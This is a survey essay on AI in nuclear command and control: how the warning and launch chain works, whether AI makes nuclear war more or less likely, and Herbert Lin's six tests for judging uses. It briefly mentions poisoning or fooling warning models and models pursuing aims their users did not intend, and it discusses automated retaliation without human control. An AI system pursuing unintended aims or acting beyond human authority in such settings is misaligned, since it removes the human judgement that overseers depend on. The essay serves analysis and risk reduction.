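# Artificial intelligence in nuclear weapons systems: the debate over costs, benefits and tolerable uses

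## How nuclear weapons are commanded, and where AI could enter

Artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear weapons systems is software that performs tasks once reserved for human intelligence in maintaining, monitoring, planning for or commanding a state's nuclear weapons. American computers have sorted radar warning data since the 1950s, while programs that can summarise intelligence reports are very new. Nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces and must choose which of these programs to use. Analysts disagree about whether the result will make nuclear war more or less likely, and about which uses to accept. Herbert Lin of Stanford University proposed in 2025 to judge each use separately by six tests.

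A state's nuclear enterprise consists of its warheads, missiles and other delivery vehicles, the submarines and aircraft that carry them, the people, and the command systems. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is narrower, covering the people and procedures by which a state decides on nuclear use and passes on or withholds the order. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) supplies the sensors, computers and communication links that support those people. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that writers often confuse the two. He treats NC2 as the ways and NC3 as the means. A state's nuclear posture is broader than the enterprise and includes its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities as a whole.

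Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American NC3 system, from satellites to ordinary telephone lines. These components accumulated over decades without an overall design. The Pentagon assigns the system five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, force direction (carrying out or ending nuclear operations) and force management (training, deployment and maintenance). AI could be used for any of the five, but a program that schedules missile repairs raises quite different worries from one that estimates whether an attack is under way.

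### The chain from sensor to launch

The American chain of command is unusually well documented in public, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows it through an imagined Russian first strike.

The first step is detection. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of a rising missile within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track it through the middle of its flight. Detection has relied on software from the beginning. The SAGE air-defence network of the 1950s used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptor aircraft. The early missile-warning radars that followed filtered cluttered returns automatically because operators could not do it unaided. From 1970, software for the Defense Support Program satellites distinguished missile plumes from background heat by their infrared signatures.

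Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, then judge whether the signals amount to an attack. American practice calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. Fusion software combines the data into one picture. If the data still point to an attack, the officers and their superiors hold a series of conferences over secure links. They weigh the warning data in the early sessions, confirm the launch details and coordinate a response in a missile attack conference, and oversee the sending of orders in a final conference.

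The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase containing war plans and secure communication devices. The president chooses from a library of prepared options, which planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, can adapt to the crisis. An intercontinental missile may leave 15 to 30 minutes between warning and impact, and a missile from a nearby submarine only a few. If the president wants to respond before impact, everything from detection to the transmission of an order must happen within that time. Decision support, meaning software that gives assessments or options to the person deciding, would come in at this stage. Hays imagines tools that simulate an adversary's reactions in near real time.

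The president authenticates an order by reading codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once. One route uses aircraft that trail long antennas and transmit at very low radio frequencies, which penetrate seawater and reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two authorised people must act independently at critical steps, and nobody holds enough information to complete the procedure alone. Most American weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming until someone enters the correct code.

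Newer software could also help at this last stage, by detecting jamming and rerouting messages or by flagging an abnormal authentication. Hays is wary of going further because the locks' designers meant them to slow the process so that people could intervene, and a program tuned for speed could remove that pause.

### Always and never

The people who run this chain must meet two requirements, known together as "always/never". Weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, whatever damage the enemy has done, and must never launch or detonate otherwise, whether by accident or through an unauthorised act. Officials call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

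Cortino and Murphy point out that preventing unauthorised use conflicts with ensuring that authorised orders are carried out. A lock on a warhead stops a thief or a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew that never receives the code. The US Navy's E-6B aircraft can launch land-based missiles if an enemy has destroyed the control centres on the ground, and a senior officer on board may direct nuclear operations under secret rules once those centres fail. This makes retaliation more certain, but it also adds people and equipment through which a mistaken order could pass.

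In missile warning, the same tension produces two kinds of error. A false positive, an alarm without an attack, threatens "never", while a false negative, an attack without an alarm, threatens "always". A safeguard against one can increase the other. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a sensor gives a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 1,000 and misses 1 real launch in 100, and that a second, independent sensor performs equally well. If officers act only when both sensors agree, false alarms fall to 1 day in 1,000,000 (0.001 × 0.001), but missed launches rise to about 2 in 100 (1 − 0.99²). If they act on either sensor alone, missed launches fall to 1 in 10,000, but false alarms roughly double.

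Better software could lower both error rates at once, which is much of the appeal of AI in this part of the chain. But the million-to-one figure holds only if the sensors fail independently. If a single program interprets both sets of data, a flaw in it can cause the same error in both interpretations.

The danger of a false alarm depends on when a state plans to retaliate. Launch on warning means launching missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded. A state may instead wait until the first warheads explode, which Hays calls launch under attack, or until the whole strike is over. American plans include elements of all three, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear which it would choose.

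Waiting before launching is tolerable only for a state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines matter so much because an enemy that cannot find them cannot destroy them in a first strike. When every nuclear-armed state trusts its own ability to retaliate, none has a strong reason to strike first or race for an advantage, a condition analysts call strategic stability. AI can affect this stability without being involved in launch orders, for instance by changing how much warning a government expects or how safe it believes its submarines are.

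### Rules, learned models and language models

Rule-based software follows "if-then" instructions written by people. An early-warning program, for example, might flag a possible launch if a heat source is bright enough and climbs along a certain kind of path. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace which rule produced it. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, give aircraft autopilots and the control systems of nuclear power plants as examples. The weakness of such software is that it has no rules for situations nobody foresaw. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, missile early warning relies on this type of software, and human operators validate the results. They add that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems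 whose reasoning they can predict and verify.

Machine learning replaces handwritten rules with patterns that a program extracts from data. In the training phase, developers feed the program many examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. In the inference phase, operators give the finished model new data and it returns a result, usually a probability, such as a 93 per cent chance that an image shows a mobile missile launcher. Deep learning is machine learning with many layers of such calculation. It can recognise patterns that no one could write down as rules, but often nobody can explain why it gave a particular answer. It can also fail abruptly on cases unlike its training data, which engineers call brittleness. An adversary can attack either phase, by slipping corrupt examples into the training data or by crafting an input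 that causes the finished model to return a wrong result.

Nuclear uses make the data problem worse. Hruby and Miller observe that engineers have real recordings of ballistic missile launches, though they may need simulated data for newer or less tested missiles. Engineers have very few records of failed warning systems and would have to create artificial ones. A model can then do well on every test and still be only as good as its designers' guesses about what a crisis would look like.

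Language models are machine-learning systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The models use that ability to produce answers, summaries or recommendations. They can fabricate facts in fluent prose, and developers reduce the problem, without removing it, by having the model draw on outside documents as it answers. Developers call a model an agent when they connect it to other software and let it carry out a series of steps by itself. Data from another sensor will usually reveal an error in a radar track, but there may be no such check on a language model's paragraph about what a foreign leader intends, at least not within half an hour.

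### The person who checks the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and to miss what it does not flag. An operator who does this adopts the software's false positives and false negatives. People also make the opposite mistake of disregarding a sound result, which Hruby and Miller call a "trust gap". Shanahan expects automation bias to be most dangerous in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous.

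The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a system can carry out a given step. This standard is weak, because an officer with one screen, thirty seconds and a button marked "confirm" would meet it. Meaningful human control also requires that the person have the information, time and authority to judge and refuse. Several nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but specialists at a 2025 workshop found little understanding of what "meaningful" would require, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

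### What the public record shows in 2026

Accounts conflict on how much AI is already in nuclear command. The 30 people at that workshop, some of them government officials, broadly agreed that parts of the system already contained AI, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Seven months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of AI. Shanahan's article deals mostly with learned models and agents, while the Federation of American Scientists also counted rule-based programs, which it called "classic" AI. The Federation thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning for nuclear forces, but could not tell whether anyone was considering generative AI, which includes language models.

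Mishra and Reiner go further, saying machine learning is already used around nuclear warning. Their best example is Pathfinder, a NORAD program that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data had been kept in separate systems, so NORAD lacked a complete view. They also write that expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, have shortened decision times inside nuclear command, but they cite no source, so this claim deserves less weight.

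American officials now speak more favourably of AI. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention it. In October 2024 the commander of STRATCOM said that his command was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise NC3, and in March 2025 he told the Senate that it would use AI to speed up human decision-making. But as of January 2026, Hays could find no explicit American decision to use AI at the points where the critical decisions are made.

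In the most recent assessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They reported that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity was moving ahead, but that the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office business. It had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

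That ordering of priorities is less reassuring than it sounds, because Shanahan thinks AI will almost certainly enter nuclear decisions indirectly, through intelligence and conventional systems adjacent to NC3. For example, an analyst might use a language model to draft a routine assessment of troop movements. That assessment could then feed into a briefing on nuclear options, and the officials who read it might not know that AI had shaped it.

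For now, old equipment limits how far AI can enter the command system directly. Participants in the 2025 workshop doubted that much of the American system was modern enough to run current AI. Hays notes that the replacement communication satellites due by the 2030s are designed to allow AI to be added later. Engineers and officials therefore still have some time to set terms for using AI, though the workshop participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging a proposed use.

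Outsiders can check only part of this. The Pentagon keeps secret its rules for certifying NC3 equipment and the details of modern warhead locks, and public sources do not reveal how much a missile attack conference would rely on Pathfinder's picture. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that nuclear uses of AI seemed to be advancing more slowly than other military uses, "or perhaps more covertly", and nothing published since settles which is true. The American record is also a poor guide to other countries. Shanahan believes the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even harder to draw in some of them.

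## Does AI make nuclear war more or less likely? The main answers

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear states have only begun to adopt AI, so researchers lack the evidence to assess its effects empirically and can make logical arguments on both sides. Some analysts expect AI to make nuclear war more likely, others think it could make war less likely if governments are careful, and a third group judges each use separately. These views overlap a good deal because almost everyone who writes on the subject sees both risks and benefits.

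### Why AI might make nuclear war more likely

Horowitz, a political scientist who thinks some of the fears may be exaggerated, describes four ways in which AI could undermine strategic stability. The most direct is early warning. Scarce training data or deliberate deception could cause a missile-warning model to make errors, and a government that trusted it might put fewer officers on watch. AI could also help locate a state's submarines and mobile missiles, which would give that state a reason to fire first in a crisis. A government might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, with nobody on board to make a judgement. And if AI speeds up conventional war, a government that fears a very quick defeat may adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

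The danger from faster conventional war exists even if no one installs AI in a nuclear command system. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a state that lets an AI system attack the satellites an enemy uses to target conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could take the attack as a threat to its deterrent.

James Johnson, author of a book on AI and nuclear weapons, centres his argument on unintended escalation of this kind. According to a review from the Arms Control Association, an American group that promotes limits on weapons, he foresees an "AI-security dilemma" more volatile than earlier ones. A security dilemma arises when steps a state takes for its own safety alarm its rivals, who respond in kind. Johnson also warns of "catalytic nuclear war", in which a non-nuclear state or a non-state group uses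 AI to start a war between nuclear powers. A third party could try to do this by feeding a warning system fake signals of an incoming attack, a possibility Hruby and Miller describe.

Much of this is conjecture. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, an article on the old idea that nuclear deterrence leaves room for smaller wars, uses fictional scenarios. Such scenarios can show that a route to war is possible, but not how probable it is.

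In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) warns that current deep-learning models make errors, are opaque, can be hacked and may pursue aims their users did not intend, and she considers them unfit for nuclear decisions. She says engineers can make a model easier to interpret, but only by giving up some performance. She still sees benefits in using AI for narrow tasks with backup systems and human oversight. She also thinks a model's fabrications could be useful in war games, where players need practice with unexpected situations.

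Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also expect some gains, including better maintenance and faster, more accurate identification of threats. But they caution that a system could mistake space debris or a routine rocket launch for an attack. They also worry that competition will override caution, and note that neither the United States nor China addressed nuclear command in its 2025 AI action plan.

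Pessimists have not become less worried since then. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026), Daryl Kimball predicted that AI-enabled warfare would leave less time for human judgement. He fears that commanders under pressure will receive machine-generated lists of options that omit creative ways out of a crisis. He also expects the risk of catastrophe to grow as developers introduce AI agents and self-improving systems.

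### Why it might make nuclear war less likely

Horowitz doubts that militaries would be as reckless as many of these fears assume. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, so both have reasons to reject a system that might launch by mistake. Human operators make errors too, especially when tired, angry or badly trained. Software that recognises a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think. Uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stay on patrol for months could reassure a state with few nuclear weapons that some would survive an attack.

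This reply depends heavily on institutional caution. Horowitz calls Russia, which is developing the uncrewed Poseidon nuclear torpedo, "admittedly a large caveat". He also considers the objection that militaries want secure computers and still field hackable ones. He answers that a hackable system may work well until someone attacks it, whereas a badly trained algorithm can fail without any enemy, and militaries increasingly know this. But this knowledge helps only if tests can expose the flaws. Hruby and Miller surveyed the field in 2021 and found that methods for testing military AI were at a very early stage.

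Other hopeful writers attach conditions. In a 2019 paper, Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green expected nuclear states to prefer rule-based software because a failure would be so damaging. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen stability, but suggested banning or limiting fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody could recall or redirect in a crisis. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early warning could help leaders de-escalate. But she doubts that a model trained on other data would interpret a nuclear crisis correctly, since such crises are rare and each depends on the history of the states involved.

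### Judging each use separately

Hruby and Miller, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, declined to call AI good or bad as a whole. They gave each use its own assessment:

| Use of AI | Expected benefit | Main risk | Likely effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting and rerouting communications | Orders get through even under attack | New openings for hackers | Stabilising |
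| Decision support | A fuller picture and clearer options short of nuclear use | Wrong analysis passes from conventional to nuclear systems | Stabilising, if introduced carefully |
| Early warning with existing sensors | Faster and more complete assessment | Errors caused by scarce training data | Stabilising, if operators manage the risks |
| Early warning with new sensor networks | Tracking of new missiles and sight of launch preparations | The same errors, and rivals who fear for their forces | Mixed, possibly seriously destabilising |
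| Automated retaliation | Retaliation even if the leaders are dead | A machine error starts a nuclear war | Destabilising |
| Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | Longer routes that avoid defences | Hacking and unpredictable behaviour | Destabilising |

They wanted states to avoid automated retaliation and consider banning fully autonomous nuclear weapons. These are expert judgements about mostly hypothetical systems, and they include no numerical estimates.

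Whether AI seems to make nuclear war more or less likely can depend on which country is judging it. American officials see hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at very high speed, as a threat that cuts their warning time, so software that tracks these missiles looks stabilising to them. Russia says it built its hypersonic missiles to get past American missile defences, so it would see the same software as a step towards shooting them down.

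Judging each use separately has not produced full agreement either. Hruby and Miller rated decision support as relatively low-risk. Four years later, participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop placed it among the higher-risk uses, along with planning and targeting. The term covers very different tools, from programs that pick out interesting frames of drone video to programs that predict what an enemy leader will do next. The workshop participants were worried about the predictive kind.

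Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, see AI's two main benefits as better early warning and forces more likely to survive a first strike. The first risk they describe is "creeping automation", in which states hand over one small task after another without deciding how far to go. They reject any "dead hand", a system with a standing order to retaliate if the leadership is destroyed. They also oppose putting nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Unlike launching a missile, sending a nuclear-armed drone on patrol doesn't require a decision to attack, and the commander would then depend on the drone's radio link and onboard software. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact.

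Depp and Scharre also think a human in the loop is not enough. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq despite having human operators. Depp and Scharre argue that nobody can watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly spot its mistake. They ask whether operators should see the raw data as well as the program's conclusion, and whether the military should require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data to agree. The wording of alerts also matters. If a program detects that a missile is being fuelled, an alert that reads "fueling" invites further inquiry, while "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion the data may not support.

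In their 2026 update, Scharre and Depp reported modest progress. The main step came in November 2024, when China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani stress that this agreement is narrow, since it leaves both countries free to use AI elsewhere in nuclear command.

The three camps list similar benefits and risks. Most of these writers count better early warning as a benefit, and nearly all count misplaced trust in machines as a risk. None of them wants a machine to decide on a launch, and Shanahan sees growing international consensus on this point. They disagree mainly about how governments will behave. In his hopeful case, Horowitz assumes that militaries will test new systems hard and reject the ones that fail, while Kimball, like Mennesson and Harjani, expects competition to push governments into moving too soon.

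### Would AI give leaders more time to decide?

The most common argument for AI in nuclear command is that it would give a leader more time. Hruby and Miller put the time now available at about 15 minutes for an attack by intercontinental missiles, and note that analysts have long associated more time with greater stability. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI processes warning data faster.
2. The minutes saved reach the leader.
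3. Rivals do not respond by moving faster themselves.
4. The leader uses the extra time well.

AI can probably process the data faster, but the gain may be small because software can shorten only the analysis, not the time before a missile comes into a radar's range. Hruby and Miller expect a modest improvement for ballistic missiles and a larger one for hypersonic missiles, which ground radars detect late. In a hypothetical case where officers take four minutes to assess a warning, software that halved this would give the leader 17 minutes instead of 15. There is also a trade-off between speed and accuracy, because a program that watches a manoeuvring missile for longer can predict its target better but leaves less time to respond.

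Hruby and Miller describe a way to gain more time. If analysts have already seen launch preparations at a site, officers could alert the leader as soon as a satellite detects a launch there, and use radar to confirm or correct the report later. But a false alarm could then reach the leader before anyone had checked it against a second sensor.

Officers who check the program's output use up some of the minutes it saves. If they skip the check, the leader gets more time but less reliable information. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that people should supervise missile detection instead of approving each step, so that the military could benefit from the machine's speed. Under that arrangement, some of the extra time comes from removing a human check. Commanders may not intend the time for deliberation. STRATCOM's stated aim is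 to speed up human decisions, which is different from giving a president longer to think. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that AI would shorten decision time, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions and raises the tempo of a conflict.

The assumption that rivals will not respond looks weak. Saltini expects a state that faces a faster and better-informed opponent to match it, change its own doctrine, or find ways to deceive or disrupt the opponent's AI. Hruby and Miller sketch such a race, in which American sensors built to track hypersonic missiles prompt Russia to look for other ways past missile defences. Both countries had taken early steps by 2021, but the rest is speculation. Rivals seem less likely to respond to software that only interprets existing sensors better, and most likely to respond to new sensors that would threaten their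 mobile missiles.

Extra time could help a leader make a better decision. A few more minutes might allow radar to confirm or refute a satellite warning, and Horowitz adds that people under less time pressure rely less on snap judgement and more on deliberate reasoning. But extra time is of little use if the leader has no independent information to consult. Lin imagines a system in which every step from the sensors to a confident recommendation is automated. The leader makes the final decision but has no other information on which to base it.

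Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Those people performed worse than others who had no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The task was very different from nuclear command, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

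The case of Stanislav Petrov, which several of these writers cite, also suggests that an officer needs not only time but also reasons from outside the warning system to doubt its report. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov, the duty officer, treated the report as a malfunction because he doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing.

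Even if all four premises hold, AI may not be the best way to gain time. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2025 that no one had tested the claimed gains in decision time and stability against alternatives, such as changes of doctrine, reorganisation or simpler technical upgrades. AI might still prove better, but some alternatives could extend decision time from minutes to hours. Lin observes that a state without missiles in fixed silos would not need to launch them on warning, and Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Such steps would also change how a state deters its enemies, and their supporters would have to justify that change separately.

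### What is known about expert opinion

Few studies have tried to measure what specialists think, and their evidence is weak. Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt surveyed 85 experts for a 2021 study of emerging technology and nuclear security. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and there is no complete list of nuclear experts to sample from. The survey also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is a poor guide to current views of language models.

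Lin instead tried to gauge sentiment in the published literature. On 26 February 2025 he used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, to look for works since 2022 containing the terms "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear weapons". He got several hundred results and judged their sentiment "predominantly negative", mainly because of fears about stability and accidental or inadvertent escalation.

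The search has limits. Lin excluded writing by the US military or about its views, as well as writing on uses of AI in arms control and verification, which probably removed many of the most favourable items. He gave no count of positive and negative works. Another researcher might get different results from the same chatbot, and people who see a danger may be more likely to publish than people who do not. Lin used the search only to introduce his article, and went on to say that these worries are a small part of what analysts should discuss.

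Even a better survey might mostly record what respondents already thought about nuclear weapons if it asked about "AI in nuclear command." Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the Federation's work on global risk, observed in its report that opinions on nuclear AI tend to follow older, almost "theological" divisions over the weapons themselves. He found that the same people argue more constructively about specific applications.

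### When and where the danger would be greatest

Horowitz (2026) argues that pessimists and optimists may each be right at different times. People tend to overrate a technology when it is new, and he expects automation bias to do the most damage at this stage. Disappointment can then produce a trust gap, where people trust the technology too little even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to superior breech-loaders. With experience, trust comes to match performance. Horowitz presents this as a conceptual model and admits that some technologies skip the early hype. He also thinks a little excess distrust could help guard against automation bias in missile warning.

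On this view, the danger is greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough about a system to deploy it while it is still unreliable. No one can confidently predict when that will be. Horowitz illustrates the uncertainty with a 2017 survey in which AI researchers estimated, on average, that it would take about 45 years to develop a program that could do mathematical research, but it took less than ten.

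Horowitz also expects governments to differ, mainly because some are more confident than others in their second-strike capability. A state that trusts its submarines to survive has little reason to rely on unproven software. North Korea or Pakistan, which may feel more vulnerable, could find automation more tempting, and so could Russia, which may rely more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. Horowitz calls this an empirical question for the years ahead. If AI makes submarines or mobile missiles easier to find, however, it will erode the confidence that he expects to keep states cautious. American restraint in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what a more vulnerable nuclear state would do, or of what the United States would do if it began to doubt that its submarines could survive.

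## Herbert Lin's proposal: judge each use by six tests

Lin's case for judging each use separately starts from the fact that nuclear forces rely on computers throughout. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, he writes that machine learning is one more way of programming a computer, so AI could be used anywhere in the nuclear enterprise that computers already are. A single verdict would have to cover uses as different as launching a missile and checking the spelling in a memo.

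Lin puts the decision to use nuclear weapons at one extreme and calls using AI for it absurd on its face. He writes that nobody has seriously proposed this and that handing the launch codes to ChatGPT is a caricature of the issue, though some proposals for automated retaliation come closer to it than he allows. Auto-complete is at the other extreme. Staff in nuclear commands almost certainly write their reports in word processors that guess the rest of a word, and no one minds. The uses worth arguing about lie in between, such as predicting which missile part is about to fail, plotting a cruise missile's best route, combining sensor data to look for signs of an air attack, or suggesting courses of action to commanders before and during a war.

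### The five principles

Lin offers governments five principles for these choices, and the six tests are part of the fourth. The first principle is that people remain the most important part of nuclear command. He objects that promises to keep a human "in the loop" leave unclear whether the loop includes the officers who assess a warning and recommend targets, or only the leader who gives the order. He also thinks that decisions on nuclear use require wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people with no real fear of nuclear war probably should not make them.

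His second principle is that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command apart from the state's nuclear posture, including any plans to launch on warning. Third, he thinks states are very unlikely to agree on acceptable limits to AI in nuclear forces, because they could not verify compliance. His fourth principle is that states are therefore left with self-restraint, which he wrote the tests to guide. The fifth is that AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by helping to screen the people who have access to weapons.

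### The six tests and the rule for using them

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a use of AI is less risky if one or more of these conditions hold:

1. The stakes are low. Operators can then gain experience from mistakes that cost little. An error in predictive maintenance may cause a minor inconvenience, while an error in recommending a course of action could have far-reaching consequences.
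2. Companies are doing something similar. The military can build on their experience and their measures of success, though civilian products do not always fit military needs.
3. People have enough time to review the output, and so can catch errors before anyone acts on them.
4. People can check the output against a clear ground truth, meaning a fact that shows whether the program was right. Programs that optimise something measurable tend to pass, and programs that judge intent do not.
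5. Operators can separate the AI from the rest of the system, so that they can carry on competently if it fails.
6. A remedy exists for the worst failures. People must be able to recognise the dangerous condition and correct it by some means that does not depend on the AI.

Lin calls these criteria "incommensurate", meaning that they share no common scale. Nobody can say, for example, how many hours of review would make up for a missing commercial counterpart. Lin therefore assigns no weights and sets no pass mark. He says policymakers should see which conditions a use meets and consider them together. In practice this means counting them, because the more conditions a use meets, the more likely it is to make sense.

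### Choosing targets before a war and during one

Lin mentions target selection only to illustrate the need for review time, contrasting targets chosen in advance with targets chosen in real time. But all six tests can be applied to both cases. Suppose one program proposes targets for a war plan that staff will revise for months, and another proposes new targets during a war.

The wartime program clearly fails the stakes test, since an error could kill a great many people within an hour. The peacetime program is harder to score, because a planner who catches a bad suggestion loses an afternoon, but a suggestion nobody catches stays in the plan until a war.

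Neither program has a close commercial counterpart, so each partly passes this test at best. Delivery companies assign scarce vehicles to many destinations, which resembles assigning warheads to a list of targets, but no company decides what belongs on such a list. The programs also differ in review time, because planners have months and a wartime staff may have minutes.

Whether the wartime program passes the ground-truth test depends on which of Lin's wordings is used. Analysts can check whether a building is a missile depot, but not whether destroying it would persuade an enemy to stop. In wartime, a report on a mobile launcher's position may be out of date before anyone confirms it. Lin's article requires "comprehensive, accurate, and timely data", so the program fails. In his slides for a November talk, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) relaxes this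 to ground truth "in principle if not in practice". Under that wording, the program could pass the test on the factual part of its work.

Planners can switch off the peacetime program and return to their earlier methods, whereas a wartime staff that has come to depend on its program may be unable to keep up without it. Planners can also remedy an error in a plan until an order arrives, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

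The peacetime program clearly passes three tests (review time, separability and remedy) and arguably part of the other three, while the wartime program clearly passes none. This verdict is sensible, but it depends mostly on how much time is available. When time is short, people cannot review the output, fall back on older methods or repair a mistake, so a use that fails one of these three tests will tend to fail them all. The six tests therefore provide fewer than six independent pieces of evidence.

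### Lin's scores for nuclear command

In the same slides, Lin applied the tests to the five functions of nuclear command. He called the result a "strawman", a draft for others to argue with.

| Test | Force management | Planning | Situation monitoring | Force direction | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but |
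| Time for review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ground truth | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Separable | Yes | Sometimes | Depends | No | No |
| Remedy | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | No |
| Lin's total | 6 | 5 | About 4 | 2 | 1 |

Lin's totals are correct if "sometimes" and "depends" each count as half a pass and "usually" counts as a full pass. In effect, he gives the tests equal weight and adds up the results, although he writes that the tests share no scale.

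Some of the entries are doubtful. Lin scores planning as low-stakes, yet planners write the options from which a president would choose. He gives situation monitoring a "yes" for review time, which is fair for weekly photographs of a submarine base but not for a missile that will land in 15 minutes. These functions are too broad for a single score, and a method meant to judge each use separately needs narrower categories.

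Cybersecurity for nuclear command systems, where Scharre and Depp reported continuing work, fits the tests better. Companies use similar software, investigators can usually establish whether an intrusion took place, and operators could disconnect a monitoring program. But a program that blocks attacks automatically has to act in seconds, and it could stop a genuine order if it blocked the wrong message. A program that only raises an alarm would do better on the tests of stakes, review time and remedy.

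The tests seem most useful for this kind of comparison, between two designs of the same system. Lin makes a similar comparison in his example of a remedy. He writes that an AI system that launched missiles would be less risky if someone could disable any missiles it launched by accident. He adds that this is not an argument for entrusting launches to AI.

### Objections to the method

No one appears to have published a reply to Lin's tests. Horowitz cites the article in a footnote but does not discuss the tests. The objections below draw on general arguments about nuclear AI by Horowitz, Shanahan and others, and on Lin's own remarks.

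Lin's subtitle mentions "costs and benefits", but all six tests concern risk. Low risk is a good reason to permit a use, but not a reason to pay for it. Auto-complete, for example, would pass nearly all the tests, though no one's security depends on it.

In the November slides, Lin sorted possible uses by how much they would help. He expects the greatest gains in force management and situation monitoring, from combining large volumes of varied data. He expects modest improvements in the care and design of warheads. He expects very little from speeding up the step between a launch order and a launch, from software that assesses an adversary's intent, or from AI in missile warning, which is constrained by physics.

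Comparing these estimates with the test scores makes some cases easy to judge. Force management has a large expected benefit and passes all six tests, while force direction passes two and has little expected benefit. Situation monitoring is harder to judge because its expected benefit is large but its score is middling, so a government has to decide how much risk to accept. That decision will differ between countries. Hruby and Miller expect each state's adoption of AI to depend partly on its perceived needs and its acceptance of risk. This may be a reason to leave benefits out of a checklist meant for every nuclear state.

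Counting passes raises a more serious problem, because several minor passes can outweigh one fatal failure. A hypothetical program that checks new software for the electronic locks on warheads would pass four of the six tests, as many as situation monitoring. Companies test software in similar ways, engineers have months to review the results, they can establish whether a reported flaw is real, and they can stop using the program at any time. But a flaw that the program missed might first appear in a war, when nobody could correct it. The lock might then reject a valid code or open with an invalid one.

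In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose a method that avoids this, borrowed from nuclear power regulation. By 1986 the American regulator had set a benchmark for reactors: the average chance of a large radioactive release should be below 1 in 1,000,000 per year of operation. Such a benchmark fixes the outcome and leaves engineers some freedom in how to reach it. Saltini and Pan want governments to agree on a similar ceiling for the chance of accidental nuclear launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Engineers would then draw event trees, which trace how an initial fault could get past successive safeguards, and estimate the probability of each path.

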